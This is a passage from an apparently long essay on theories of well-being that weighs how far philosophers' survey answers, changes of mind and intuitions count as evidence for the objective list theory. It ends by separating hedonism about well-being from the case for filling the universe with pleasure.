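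Arneson went further than these difficulties required, by also denying that a person must endorse something to benefit from it. Many philosophers who believe in objective goods still think the person's attitude matters. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing in a life adds to its value unless the person endorses it, so a misanthrope who thinks love worthless gains nothing when others love him. Arneson answered with the example of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem but denies that it does her life any good, because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly aesthetic theory. It seems wrong that the theory could cancel the benefit. Arneson agreed that she would be even better off if she valued the poem.

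Samantha is a good counterexample to the view that any refusal counts, however foolish. She is less of a problem for Heathwood, because Ira let his friendships lapse after years of experience and had no silly theory about them. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* proposes a compromise: an item on the list benefits someone unless she would rationally reject it after reflection. Samantha's poem would then probably benefit her, while Ira's friendships might not benefit him. But this brings idealised attitudes back, as a veto, into the theory from which Arneson had removed them.

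Arneson's change deserves some weight because it led him to an unwelcome conclusion that his 1989 theory had avoided. If people can be badly wrong about their own good, a government could in principle benefit them by overriding even their considered choices. He accepted this in principle and gave other grounds for restraint, such as the value of autonomy, the limited competence of states and the stigma that interference causes.

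In *Human Flourishing Versus Desire Satisfaction*, Arneson (1999) acknowledges the strong influence of a 1993 essay by T. M. Scanlon, much as Singer acknowledges Parfit's influence. Scanlon and Parfit worked on many of the same problems and knew each other's arguments well. Arneson's and Singer's departures from desire theory are therefore weaker evidence against it than if each had found the same fault independently.

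### Why well-known conversions are a biased sample

Conversions become well known when they surprise people. A famous utilitarian who takes up an unpopular theory gives interviews about it, while a less famous philosopher who drifts towards the majority view may never mention it. Suppose twenty philosophers convert to hedonism and sixty to objective list theory, and others remember half of the first group but only a tenth of the second. The known cases would then include ten converts to hedonism and six to objective list theory, although three times as many philosophers had converted to the latter.

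Philosophers who think hard about the alternatives and keep their view leave even less trace. They may have reflected as long as Singer did, and the fact that they kept their view is just as relevant to the question of convergence. Changes of mind in graduate school are also mostly invisible, because they happen before the person has published the earlier view.

It can also be hard to say whether someone has converted. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986) is often listed among the informed-desire theories, but Arneson calls the position complex and "not unambiguously a full-information account". Because Griffin's starting point is so mixed, it is difficult to count him as a convert whatever view he took later. Titles can mislead too. Arneson's *Description of Research*, a summary of his work, lists a 1999 article called "Equal Opportunity for Welfare Defended and Recanted", which sounds like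 a retraction of his theory of well-being. But the thesis in the title is that justice requires equal opportunity for welfare, and one can give that up without changing one's view of what welfare is.

### The same philosophers in 2009 and 2020

A fairer sample would include people whether or not they had changed their minds. The two PhilPapers surveys come closest to providing one, because some philosophers answered both. Bourget and Chalmers reported the first survey in *What do philosophers believe?* (2014). It had 30 questions, all of which the second survey repeated. The well-being question was new in 2020, so the surveys can't show how answers to it changed over time. The repeated questions, a few of which concern related subjects, can still show how much experienced philosophers change their views in eleven years.

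PhilPapers measures changes of view by "swing", which is an answer's relative strength in 2020 minus its relative strength in 2009. Relative strength is the percentage of people who chose only that answer, minus the average percentage across all the named answers to the question. Subtracting the average matters because the 2020 survey made it easier to endorse several answers at once, which generally lowered the percentages for single answers.

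Among people who took both surveys, the swing was under two points on 37 of the 67 answers for which the editors published figures. The largest was 5.9 points. The editors take this to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views.

Normative ethics, the theory of which acts are right, was one of the questions on which philosophers' views changed more. Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, so both kinds of utilitarian that Singer has been are consequentialists. Deontologists think that some duties hold whatever the outcome, and virtue ethicists start from good character.

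| Answer, same people | 2009 | 2020 | Change | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +2.7 | +4.4 |
| Other | 31.8% | 36.8% | +5.0 | |

For consequentialism, the average of the three named answers was 22.7% in 2009 and 21.1% in 2020. Its relative strength therefore fell from 6.7 to 2.6, a swing of −4.0 after rounding.

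These percentages fit a group of 337 people, of whom 99 chose consequentialism alone in 2009 and 80 did so in 2020. "Other" grew by 17 people, nearly as many as consequentialism lost. It includes anyone who endorsed more than one theory, so some of the apparent loss may be people who used the new survey's extra options to add a second theory to consequentialism. The 337 are about a third of the 931 philosophers whom the editors surveyed in 2009. The rest had retired, died or left the profession, or chose not to take part again.

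We also can't tell from a net loss of 19 how many people moved. Nineteen could have left with nobody joining, or 60 could have left with 41 joining. The difference matters because the usual test for paired answers divides the net change by the square root of the number who moved in either direction. That gives 19/√19, or about 4.4 standard errors, in the first case and 19/√101, or about 1.9, in the second, which could well be chance. People also tick different boxes at different times without having changed their minds, which adds to the apparent movement in both directions.

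Offsetting changes can also hide a pattern that bears on convergence. Imagine 90 philosophers, of whom 60 accept an objective list and 30 accept something else. Over a decade, 6 of the 60 give up the list and 6 of the 30 take it up. A survey at the end finds 60 and 30 again, so the swing is zero. Yet twelve people have changed their minds, and those who did not accept the list were twice as likely to adopt it (one in five) as its supporters were to abandon it (one in ten). If those rates continued, the split would stay at two to one, and the profession would never agree on the list even though it was the more attractive theory on reflection. Detecting this would require knowing how many people moved from each answer to each other answer, but the published comparison gives only the totals.

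The fall in consequentialism is, at most, mild evidence that long reflection does not lead philosophers towards hedonistic utilitarianism. The largest swing among these respondents, on the trolley problem, is similar evidence. In that problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person. The share who said it should not be diverted rose from 6.2% in 2009 to 10.7% in 2020. But someone can hold either consequentialism or hedonism about well-being without the other, so the number of hedonists could have risen while consequentialism fell.

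Changes across the whole profession are a poor substitute for changes in individuals' views. The swing against consequentialism was four points among people who answered both surveys, but only half a point at departments comparable to those in the first. On whether any knowledge is independent of experience, the departments moved towards "yes" by 4.3 points while the individuals moved away from it by 1.5. The editors attribute much of the gap between departments and individuals, across all the questions, to younger faculty who had not taken the first survey. A profession can therefore move towards a view while its longer-serving members move away from it. If that happened with well-being, a growing majority would be due more to hiring and teaching than to continued reflection.

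Beliefs that accompany the objective list theory give no clear indirect evidence of a trend in support for it. At comparable departments, opinion swung 3.4 points from objective towards subjective aesthetic value, which should slightly favour the list's rivals. Among people who answered twice, the swing was 1.5 points the other way. Since the correlation between objective aesthetic value and the objective list was only 0.38, even the larger swing would probably accompany a change of little more than one point in support for the list.

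### Which theory prevailed, from Bentham to 2020

Hedonism was the leading theory in the British utilitarian tradition from Bentham, in the late eighteenth century, to Sidgwick, in the late nineteenth. Mill claimed that "there is in reality nothing desired except happiness" (quoted in Reichlin) and inferred that happiness alone is good. Sidgwick improved the theory by resting the same conclusion on what people have reason to desire. He argued that reflection justifies our regard for knowledge, beauty and virtue only so far as they contribute to the happiness of sentient beings.

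Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore and W. D. Ross rejected that conclusion. Moore thought that a beautiful thing and the appreciation of it together form a whole that is good in itself. Ross's 1930 list of goods contained virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of pleasure according to virtue. These lists look like forerunners of those Parfit and Hooker discuss, but Moore and Ross were mainly asking what makes the world better. A hedonist about well-being could accept that everything on Ross's list makes the world better. So this was a defeat for hedonism about value in general, but it's less clear how many philosophers changed their minds about what benefits a person.

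Preference theories took over for a reason that had little to do with either debate. Bronsteen and colleagues, following a history by L. W. Sumner, explain that economists turned to preferences because they could observe them in people's choices, whereas happiness seemed impossible to measure. At first economists used preference satisfaction as a stand-in for happiness, but over the following decades they forgot this and began to treat preference satisfaction as well-being itself. Philosophers also adopted preference theories, but they mostly appealed to the preferences people would have if well informed, while economists relied on the choices people actually make. Nozick published the experience machine in 1974, when this change was under way. By 2000, on this account, preference theory was dominant and the happiness theory was in disrepute.

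Two developments then weakened the preference view. The economist Amartya Sen and others argued for objective measures of how people live, partly because the preference view had proved a poor guide to policy. Psychologists also found ways to measure happiness, which removed the original reason for using preferences as a substitute for it. The preference view has survived better in economics. According to Roberto Fumagalli, of King's College London, welfare economists still commonly use preference satisfaction as their standard of welfare, and some of their recent critics want to replace it with people's opportunities.

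In the 2020 survey, about half of the philosophers chose an objective list and fewer than a fifth chose desire satisfaction. The claim that preference theory was dominant in 2000 is probably about something different. Historians judge dominance by what philosophers publish and argue about, whereas a survey counts what they believe, including those who never write on the subject. This explanation is likelier than such a fast reversal in opinion. Reichlin wrote in 2025 that hedonism and desire theory had dominated contemporary discussion, although both had been far behind the objective list in the survey five years earlier. Desire theory may have been a view that everyone had to answer but most philosophers never held, though there is no survey from 2000 to check this against.

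### The revival of hedonism

Hedonism also found new defenders in these years. In a 2004 book, the American philosopher Fred Feldman defended a version that emphasises the attitude of enjoying something rather than bodily sensations of pleasure. Ben Bramble, who questioned the usual reading of the experience machine, published a defence of hedonism in 2016.

Roger Crisp set out his own case for hedonism in *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), which he presented at a workshop for philosophers and psychologists. He quotes Sumner's remark that "time and philosophical fashion have not been kind to hedonism" and argues that recent philosophers had dismissed it too readily. The question had practical importance for the psychologists, because if hedonism is true, the pleasant and unpleasant feelings they were measuring are all that matters to well-being.

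Much of the paper is about what pleasure is, which had been one of the theory's weak points. Like Parfit, Crisp could find no sensation that all pleasures share. Shelly Kagan, another American philosopher, had suggested that pleasantness might be like volume, which a bell and a horn can have in common although they sound quite different. Crisp was not persuaded, because we can hear that two sounds are equally loud but find no such common quality when we attend to different pleasures.

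He therefore turns to preference-hedonism, on which an experience is pleasant because the person wants it. If this means wanting the experience to continue, there are obvious exceptions. Someone may enjoy a whiff of scent partly because it is fleeting, and would feel sick if it lasted. Sumner had added that one can want an experience to go on and then find that it has stopped being enjoyable. Crisp avoids both problems by requiring that the person want that very experience while she is having it. She must also want it because of how it feels. Otherwise a stressed artist who thinks stress valuable for its own sake would count as enjoying it.

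This theory is better than the one Moore's generation rejected, and it shows that hedonists have learned from their critics, but it is also closer to desire theory. Crisp also says that a true hedonist should explain the goodness of pleasant experiences by their being pleasant, not by their satisfying a desire. If being pleasant just is being wanted in a certain way, those two explanations are hard to distinguish. Feldman's emphasis on attitudes moves hedonism about as far from Bentham.

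These defences have made hedonism respectable but, as far as anyone can tell, not popular. In 2020, long after Feldman's book and Crisp's paper, 12.7% of philosophers endorsed hedonism or experientialism. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so support could have risen from, say, 5% or fallen from 20%. But a share this small could reflect a general return to hedonism only if almost no philosophers had endorsed it before.

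### Convergence, cycle or fashion

The field has moved from hedonism to pluralism, then to preference theories and back to pluralism, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the field goes round in circles. There are only three main theories, so once each has been the leading one, the next change must bring one of them back. Philosophers who were approaching the truth but took a wrong turn in the middle could produce this sequence, as could philosophers who were following fashion.

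The leading theory changed partly because of what researchers could measure. Preference theories gained ground when economists could observe preferences but not happiness, and interest in happiness returned when psychologists learned to measure it. How easily something can be measured has no bearing on whether it is good for people. Arguments contributed too, since Nozick's experience machine did a lot of damage to hedonism, and Parfit's and Scanlon's work did the same to desire theory. But a good part of the change seems to have been fashion, because the history of the subject might well have looked different if measurement had developed in a different order, without anyone reasoning better or worse.

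Philosophers have made progress in ruling out some views. Bronsteen and colleagues think that very few philosophers, if any, still hold that satisfying just any desire makes a life better. Desire theorists responded to objections by idealising the desires, and hedonists by revising their account of pleasure. Each camp gave up the crudest version of its theory but kept the central claim. Philosophers have therefore converged somewhat on which arguments fail, but the choice between pleasure, informed desire and an objective list remains roughly where Parfit left it in 1984.

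Singer and Arneson both gave up desire theory as its problems were becoming widely known, so their cases partly repeat the evidence from the profession as a whole. Anyone predicting the outcome of long reflection from the leading theory of the day would have predicted hedonism in 1880, probably pluralism in 1930, and idealised preferences in 2000. The objective list majority of 2020 may last longer, but philosophers in each earlier period had also read their predecessors and thought they had found where they had gone wrong.

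## How far philosophers' judgments can be trusted as expert evidence

About half of the philosophers surveyed in 2020 favoured the objective list theory. If philosophers are experts on well-being as physicists are on heat, their support is a strong reason to believe the theory. But experiments since about 2010 have found that philosophers were little or no more consistent than other people in judging the imagined cases tested, which were mostly about killing some people to save others. Philosophers' agreement is also weaker evidence if they learned from the same teachers and books.

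### The expertise defence

Philosophers test theories against their judgments about cases, so whatever distorts those judgments can distort the theories too. From the early 2000s, experimental philosophers put thought experiments to samples of people and reported that the answers varied with things that should not matter, such as the order in which people read the cases. Some of these experimenters concluded that philosophers should stop relying on imagined cases altogether.

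The most popular reply is that nearly all the participants in these experiments were laypeople, and the public's mistakes in mathematics are no reason to doubt mathematicians. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini describes this analogy with mathematics and physics as the usual way to express the claim that philosophical training makes people's intuitions more reliable. A trained philosopher ought to read a case more carefully than a student, and to notice when two cases differ only in their wording.

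In 2010, Jonathan Weinberg and three colleagues challenged the analogy. *(Philosophical) Disagreements are not Rational*, an essay that discusses the debate, describes them as arguing that philosophical expertise is unlike expertise in areas such as chess, where training is known to make a difference. A chess player who misjudges a position usually loses, and over thousands of games her judgment improves. A philosopher who misjudges Nagel's betrayed man has no such result to learn from, and can be corrected only by colleagues, who may have made the same mistake.

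This argument does not show that philosophers' judgments are bad. Mathematicians rarely get feedback from nature either, but other mathematicians can check their proofs line by line. Philosophers can similarly check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but they have no comparable way to check the premise that the betrayed man's life is going badly.

Philosophers are divided over the use of intuitions. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 49.5% of respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29.0% rejected it.

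### Order and wording

Experiments can show whether training protects philosophers from bias. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) used pairs of cases that most philosophers know well. One pair was the trolley problem and its footbridge version, in which the only way to save five people is to push a heavy man into the trolley's path.

Most people think it worse to push the man than to divert the trolley, but the order in which they read the two cases affects whether they judge the acts alike. People who read about pushing first, and condemn it, are more likely to condemn diverting the trolley as well. Those who read about diverting first tend to accept it and still condemn pushing. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected academics in other fields and people outside universities. Among 91 respondents with a philosophy PhD and a specialism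 or competence in ethics, 50% rated the acts alike when diverting came first and 75% did when pushing came first.

The order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. According to the doctrine of double effect, it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. This would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley, because pushing him uses his body to stop it. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading about diverting first, and 46% after pushing first. When the experimenters also varied the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, the figures were 70% and 28%. He concludes that philosophers use their skill less to apply principles consistently than to find principles that justify judgments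 they have already made.

Jeremy Pierce, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, objected that this treats a respectable method as a fallacy. Many philosophers think we should start from judgments about cases and look for principles that fit them, and the respondents seem to have done that. Schwitzgebel answered that the order of two questions had influenced the judgments, and that a philosopher who learned she had accepted a principle because of that order would not consider it a good reason to accept the principle.

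Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested philosophers' expertise under more favourable conditions. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told a random half to think about arguments on both sides and about other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others.

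This experiment also tested the effect of wording, using a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read the same options in terms of deaths, so that under the first programme 600 people will die. Both programmes save 200 people on average, but philosophers, like people in general, usually preferred the certain one when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

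| Test | What changed | Philosophers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated diverting and pushing alike (2012) | Diverting first, then pushing first | 54%, 73% | Other academics: 55%, 71% |
| Rated the two trolley cases alike (2015) | Diverting first, then second | Ethics specialists: 26%, 56% | Other philosophers: 42%, 52% |
| Preferred the gamble (2015) | "Saved", then "die" | 32%, 79% | Other academics: 43%, 83% |

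Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no kind of expertise that reduced either effect. Philosophers who knew these cases were as susceptible as those who did not. So were those who claimed expertise on the specific issue or said they already had a stable opinion about it. Making them reflect did not reduce the effects either. The ethics specialists' larger shift may be due to chance, because there were only 99 of them and the experimenters compared many subgroups.

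The evidence that order changes philosophers' judgments about cases is much better than the evidence that it changes the theories they accept. In 2015, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when the diverting case came first and 62% when it came second, a small difference in the opposite direction from the earlier result. The 2015 questionnaire differed in several ways from the earlier one, so the earlier result may still be real under some conditions. Even so, survey questions about theories, such as the one on well-being, may be less vulnerable to order effects than these experiments suggest.

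The effect of wording may also be partly reasonable. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600". On that reading, the certain programme is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem participants saw as in the first, and it did not. They also say their own results surprised them. They would not expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose papers made the trolley problem famous, to change her mind about it depending on which case she read first.

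### The same effect in the PhilPapers Survey

Bourget and Chalmers looked for order effects in the 2020 survey, which asked about both trolley cases. Among respondents who chose one of the named answers, 89.2% of those asked first about diverting the trolley said that one should divert it, compared with 77.5% of those who had already answered the footbridge question. This difference of about 12 points is far too large to be due to chance.

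The order effect came almost entirely from people who would not push the man. Among them, support for diverting the trolley was 83.6% when that question came first and 67.1% when it came second. Nearly everyone who would push the man would also divert the trolley, whatever the order. Respondents who had just refused to kill one person to save five seem to have felt some pressure to be consistent. Wanting to be consistent is a virtue in a philosopher, but it is no guide to which of two conflicting judgments she should give up. For some respondents, that choice seems to have depended on the order of the questions.

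The editors also tested nine other pairs of related questions, such as the one about God and the one about why the universe seems suited to life. After correcting for the number of tests, they found no order effect in any of these pairs. They then compared every question with every other, making 9,900 comparisons in all. Only two results had less than a one in ten thousand probability of arising by chance, and chance would produce about one. One of the two was the trolley effect, and the other linked two questions with no obvious connection. Strong order effects therefore seem uncommon in philosophers' answers to general questions.

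### Later experiments

By 2021, experimenters had tested moral philosophers for only a handful of biases. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, broadened the range by adapting tests of five well-known biases to moral scenarios, which they gave to laypeople and expert moral philosophers. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five swimmers. Carl can divert it by making a noise, but it will then kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise. Some read that this would result in the five swimmers being saved, and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed.

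Across the five scenarios, the wording affected both philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Changing "saved" to "killed" in the shark case significantly affected only the laypeople. The wording of a version of the disease problem affected both groups, though philosophers less. In a discussion of the results, Schwitzgebel asked whether the philosophers' advantages would remain significant after correcting for testing several effects at once. Wiegmann replied that the advantage in the disease problem would, but the one in the shark case would not.

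Philosophers' advantage in the disease problem conflicts with the 2015 study, in which they were at least as susceptible to the wording as other academics. Schwitzgebel wondered whether sampling error or a difference in the materials or participants explained the conflict. The comparison groups are an obvious possible explanation, since the people he compared philosophers with also had graduate degrees. If higher education in general gives some protection against the effect of wording, philosophers could do better than the public without doing better than other academics.

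Horvath and Wiegmann think that philosophers are probably less prone than laypeople to some biases, but that this does little to support the case for philosophers' expertise, because nobody can tell which biases those are without running experiments. They also cast doubt on an earlier finding by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) that philosophers, like laypeople, judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it themselves or watching somebody else do it. Horvath and Wiegmann found no such effect in either group, although their study was large enough to have a good chance of detecting it.

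Another response is that these biases don't matter if intuitions are not evidence of moral truth. A commenter on Horvath and Wiegmann's article held that thought experiments only reveal what we are already committed to. Horvath replied that biases would still be a problem, because they would often keep us from finding out what our commitments are. His reply also applies to idealised preferences. Someone who doubts that there are facts about value can still want to know what people would prefer on reflection, and answers that depend on the order of the questions are a poor guide to that.

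### What the experiments imply for well-being

Most of these experiments concern killing, and judgments about well-being may not be equally unstable. Deciding whether one may kill the man on the footbridge means weighing two strong moral convictions against each other. Judging Ira's friendships or the grass-counter's hobby involves no comparable conflict, though it may be difficult in other ways.

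The most direct test on well-being is Löhr's study of the experience machine, in which philosophers answered only slightly more consistently than laypeople. The survey editors also compared every question with every other, and the well-being question showed no order effect that met their strict threshold. This is only mildly reassuring, because with 727 people endorsing exactly one theory, a shift of ten points would probably not have met that threshold.

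The size of a bias matters as much as whether there is one. In the survey, 53.2% supported the objective list and 18.6% supported desire theory. If a bias as large as the trolley effect had moved 12 points of support from desire theory to the list, removing it would still leave the list ahead, by about 41% to 31%, with hedonism further behind. A bias as large as the effect of using "saved" or "die", which moved 47% of philosophers, could reverse any of these rankings. Researchers haven't found a bias that large in philosophers' judgments about which theory of well-being is true, but they don't seem to have looked very hard.

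The specialists' answers are the survey's other direct evidence on expertise about well-being. Specialists supported desire theory less than other respondents did, and this was the only significant difference between the two groups' answers.

### What else predicts philosophers' views

Philosophers seem to be unusually good at some kinds of reasoning. Psychologists measure one of them with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short problems with tempting wrong answers. A typical problem asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Nick Byrd's *One Way To Do Philosophy* cites a 2010 study of 4,000 people in which those with philosophical training did up to three times as well on such tests as those without it. People who already check their first answers may be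 more likely to study philosophy, so the training may not have caused the difference.

This skill is useful for finding a flaw in an argument about desire theory. It is less clear that the skill helps anyone judge whether the betrayed man is badly off, because the first answer may be right, and no calculation can correct it if it is wrong. The results on reflection and on bias are therefore compatible. Philosophers may be better than other people at working out what follows from their judgments without starting from better judgments.

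In later studies of 1,299 people, some of them philosophers, Byrd asked whether reflection predicts philosophical views. People who did worse on reflection tests were more likely to believe in God, even after he allowed for differences in education, personality and other factors. Most of the other associations faded with these adjustments. More of them would probably have survived if reflection strongly favoured one side of most philosophical disputes. But these tests measure whether someone stops to check an answer, which is a small part of the long reflection that idealised preferences would require.

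Personality may also affect philosophers' judgments. Among laypeople, extraverts are more likely to judge that someone can act freely even if earlier causes determined everything she does. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (Schulz, Cokely and Feltz, 2011) reports the same tendency among people with verifiable expertise in the free will debate. If the result is right, years of studying the arguments about free will do not remove the influence of personality.

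David Yaden and Derek Anderson looked for such influences more widely by asking 314 professional philosophers the thirty questions of the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, along with questions about their personalities, habits and experiences. Personality and demographic characteristics predicted little or nothing about their views. Philosophers with a greater interest in numbers were more likely to accept consequentialism and to think that the mind is physical. Those who had used psychedelics or marijuana were more likely to think that morality and beauty are subjective, and those who reported a transformative experience were more likely to believe in God.

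A trait can predict a belief without discrediting it. Being good with numbers may make consequentialism seem more plausible because it helps people see how much is at stake when many lives are involved, or because it draws them to any theory that involves adding things up. Only the second explanation would be a reason to distrust the belief. Singer's debunking arguments face the same difficulty.

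None of Yaden and Anderson's thirty questions was about well-being. The closest was on whether aesthetic value is objective, and views on that correlate with acceptance of the objective list theory. Some of the theory's support may therefore depend on philosophers' experiences as well as their arguments, but the link is too indirect to quantify.

### Who chooses which subject

Specialists' answers can also mislead because people choose their specialisms. The clearest example in the 2020 survey is the philosophy of religion. Among respondents who chose between theism and atheism, 78% of specialists in that field were theists, compared with 17% of everyone else. Theists may be more likely to choose the field in the first place, so this gap is not strong evidence that reflection leads to belief in God.

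The alternative is that believers are more likely to take up the subject. If that is the whole explanation and nobody changed their mind, theists must be about twelve times as likely as atheists to specialise in it. This is plausible, because someone who thinks that God exists has a reason to spend a career on the question, while most atheists work on other things. Respondents weren't asked what they believed before they specialised, so we can't tell from the survey how much of the gap is due to selection.

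The survey found nothing so extreme in value theory, perhaps because every theory of well-being leaves its supporters with something to study. Selection could still have a subtler effect. A convinced hedonist may consider the philosophical question settled and move to psychology or economics to work on measuring pleasure, while philosophers who think well-being has several parts have more left to argue about within philosophy. Nobody has tested this, but it would leave list theorists overrepresented among specialists even if reflection favoured neither side.

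Selection also affects who becomes a philosopher. Students who think that questions about value are really questions about feelings may prefer psychology, and so never appear in a survey of philosophers. A fair test would ask students about well-being before their first philosophy course and again twenty years later, including those who left the subject.

### How many independent opinions there are

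Shared training reduces the value of agreement among philosophers. Suppose that several people each estimate something. If their errors are independent, the errors tend to cancel, and the average estimate becomes more accurate as more people are added. But if everyone has learned from the same misleading example, their errors are in the same direction and do not cancel.

Let *r* be the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of their average error is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one person's error. For *m* independent people it would be 1/*m* times that variance. Setting these equal gives the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

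*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The well-being question had 967 answers. If the correlation *r* between philosophers' errors about it is only 0.1, those answers count for about as much as 10 independent ones, since *m* = 967 / (1 + 966 × 0.1) = 967/97.6 ≈ 9.9. Asking 2,000 philosophers of the same kind would hardly help, because *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is 10.

If a question has two possible answers and each philosopher has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 967 independent philosophers would almost certainly be right. The majority of only 11 (an odd number, to avoid ties) would be right about 75% of the time.

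The figure of 0.1 is an assumption. A correlation of 0.01 would leave about 91 independent opinions, and one of 0.3 would leave about three. Nobody can measure the correlation directly, because measuring philosophers' errors requires knowing the right answer. The formula also treats every pair of philosophers alike, although two people with the same supervisor presumably share more errors than two who trained on different continents. But even a small correlation greatly reduces the number of independent opinions, so the number of respondents is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. The survey's margin of error indicates only how accurately the survey measured what philosophers think, not whether they are right.

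There is good reason to expect some correlation between the respondents' judgments. Most were analytic philosophers who will have read many of the same books, and most will have met the experience machine alongside hedonism, often as a refutation of it. In a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Mike Otsuka suggests that something like this happened with the trolley problem. Thomson introduced a variant in which the track loops back, and most moral philosophers think it permissible to turn the trolley there. Otsuka suspects that they think so partly because they first met the variant alongside the ordinary case. When he gave students a similar variant straight after a case like the footbridge one, most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person.

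If he is right, an order effect can influence a whole profession for decades. The experiments could not detect this, because they compare philosophers who see the cases in different orders, and this effect would come from everyone having seen them in the same order years ago. In a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no strong relationship between the order in which an author presents the cases and the view the author defends. But most of those authors would have learned the cases in much the same order, even if they later presented them differently.

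For the same reason, a few philosophers from a separate tradition can add more evidence than hundreds more from the same one. Ten people whose errors were independent of each other's and of the profession's would roughly double the evidence in the example above. The survey took its questions from the English-speaking analytic tradition, so it could not provide much independent evidence of this kind. It would be more informative to know whether philosophers trained mainly in Buddhist or Confucian texts also think that something besides experience makes a life go well.

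Philosophers can also agree because the same sound argument persuaded them all. If 500 of them favour an objective list theory for this reason, they are right, but their agreement does not provide 500 separate reasons to believe the theory. Anyone who knows the argument should assess it directly and give much less weight to the number of people it has persuaded.

### Whether philosophy converges

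In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015), Chalmers argued that philosophers have not largely converged on the truth about the big questions of their subject, such as how the mind is related to the body and what makes acts right. His argument has two premises:

1. Philosophers have not largely converged on answers to the big questions.
2. If they have not largely converged on any answers, they have not largely converged on the true ones.

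The second premise is hard to dispute. To support the first, Chalmers relied partly on the 2009 survey, in which more than four fifths of respondents chose the same answer on only one of thirty questions. They agreed that there is an external world and that we can know about it, which hardly anyone outside philosophy had doubted. He contrasted philosophy with mathematics and the natural sciences, where experts have come to agree on many questions that once divided them.

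Chalmers accepts that philosophers have made other kinds of progress. They understand the options better than their predecessors did, and they have better arguments. But he thinks the arguments rarely produce agreement, because people who dislike a conclusion can usually reject a premise without giving up much else they believe. In the debate about well-being, for example, a hedonist can deny that the betrayed man's life is going badly and explain why it seems to be. The hedonist's opponents find this implausible, but they can't show that it contradicts anything else the hedonist believes.

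Some philosophers reply that this way of counting leaves out the questions philosophy has already settled. Much of what people once called natural philosophy is now physics, and psychology separated from philosophy in the nineteenth century. If questions stop counting as philosophy once people find a reliable way of answering them, most of those that remain will be unsettled. This explains why philosophers disagree so much, but it gives little reason to expect agreement on well-being. Psychologists have learned to measure happiness without settling whether happiness is all that is good for people.

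Daniel Stoljar, in *Philosophical Progress* (2017), argues that each supposedly permanent question is really a series of different questions with the same name, and that philosophers have answered many of the earlier ones. Something similar has happened with well-being, where philosophers used to ask about any desire and now ask about informed desires. Stoljar's account makes the history of the subject look better than Chalmers's does. It is less helpful for predicting where opinion will end up, because it implies that philosophers will answer the present question and then disagree about the next one.

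It may also be too early to judge. Parfit ended *Reasons and Persons* by observing that few people had made non-religious ethics their life's work and that the subject was at a very early stage. If he was right, the lack of agreement so far is little evidence of what another thousand years of thought would produce. But the subject's early stage would also weaken the evidence from any agreement, including the present majority for the objective list.

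Bourget and Chalmers, the editors of the 2020 survey, decline to claim that philosophy tends towards the truth, but their respondents were moderately optimistic about progress. When asked whether there is any philosophical progress, 41.7% said there is a lot, 46.6% said a little and 3.8% said none. After the editors corrected for who had taken part and counted people who skipped the question, the share who saw a lot of progress fell to 38.3%.

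Philosophers can see a lot of progress in philosophy without thinking that their colleagues are coming to agree. The survey also asked about the most important aim of philosophy, and 55.8% of respondents endorsed understanding while 42.2% endorsed truth or knowledge, with some choosing both. Someone who mainly values understanding can think that the debate about well-being has gone very well since 1984, because philosophers now know what each theory implies about cases like the addict and the grass-counter, even though they still disagree about which theory is true.

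## From hedonism about well-being to filling the world with pleasure

Suppose philosophers did come to agree that only pleasure is good for people. Doctors and parents would then know what to aim at for those in their care. They would still have no reason to turn distant galaxies into hedonium, because hedonism about well-being is a theory of what benefits someone, and a lifeless galaxy isn't anyone. A hedonist who wants to fill the universe with pleasure needs at least these further premises:

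1. The value of a world is the sum of the well-being in it.
2. The well-being of beings we could create counts as much as that of beings who already exist.
3. We should bring about as much value as possible, without limits set by rights or promises.
4. A simple pleasure loses no value through endless repetition.
5. The matter would be conscious, so there would really be pleasure in it.

A hedonist about well-being can reject any premise on the list. Hedonistic utilitarians usually accept the ones about adding up, new beings and maximising, so it is easy to mistake an argument for hedonism for an argument for hedonium.

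### Adding up well-being

A hedonist about well-being can agree with Ross that a world is better if pleasure goes to the virtuous. She would then have to weigh the pleasure in a universe of hedonium against the justice and beauty it lacks, and she might prefer a universe with less pleasure.

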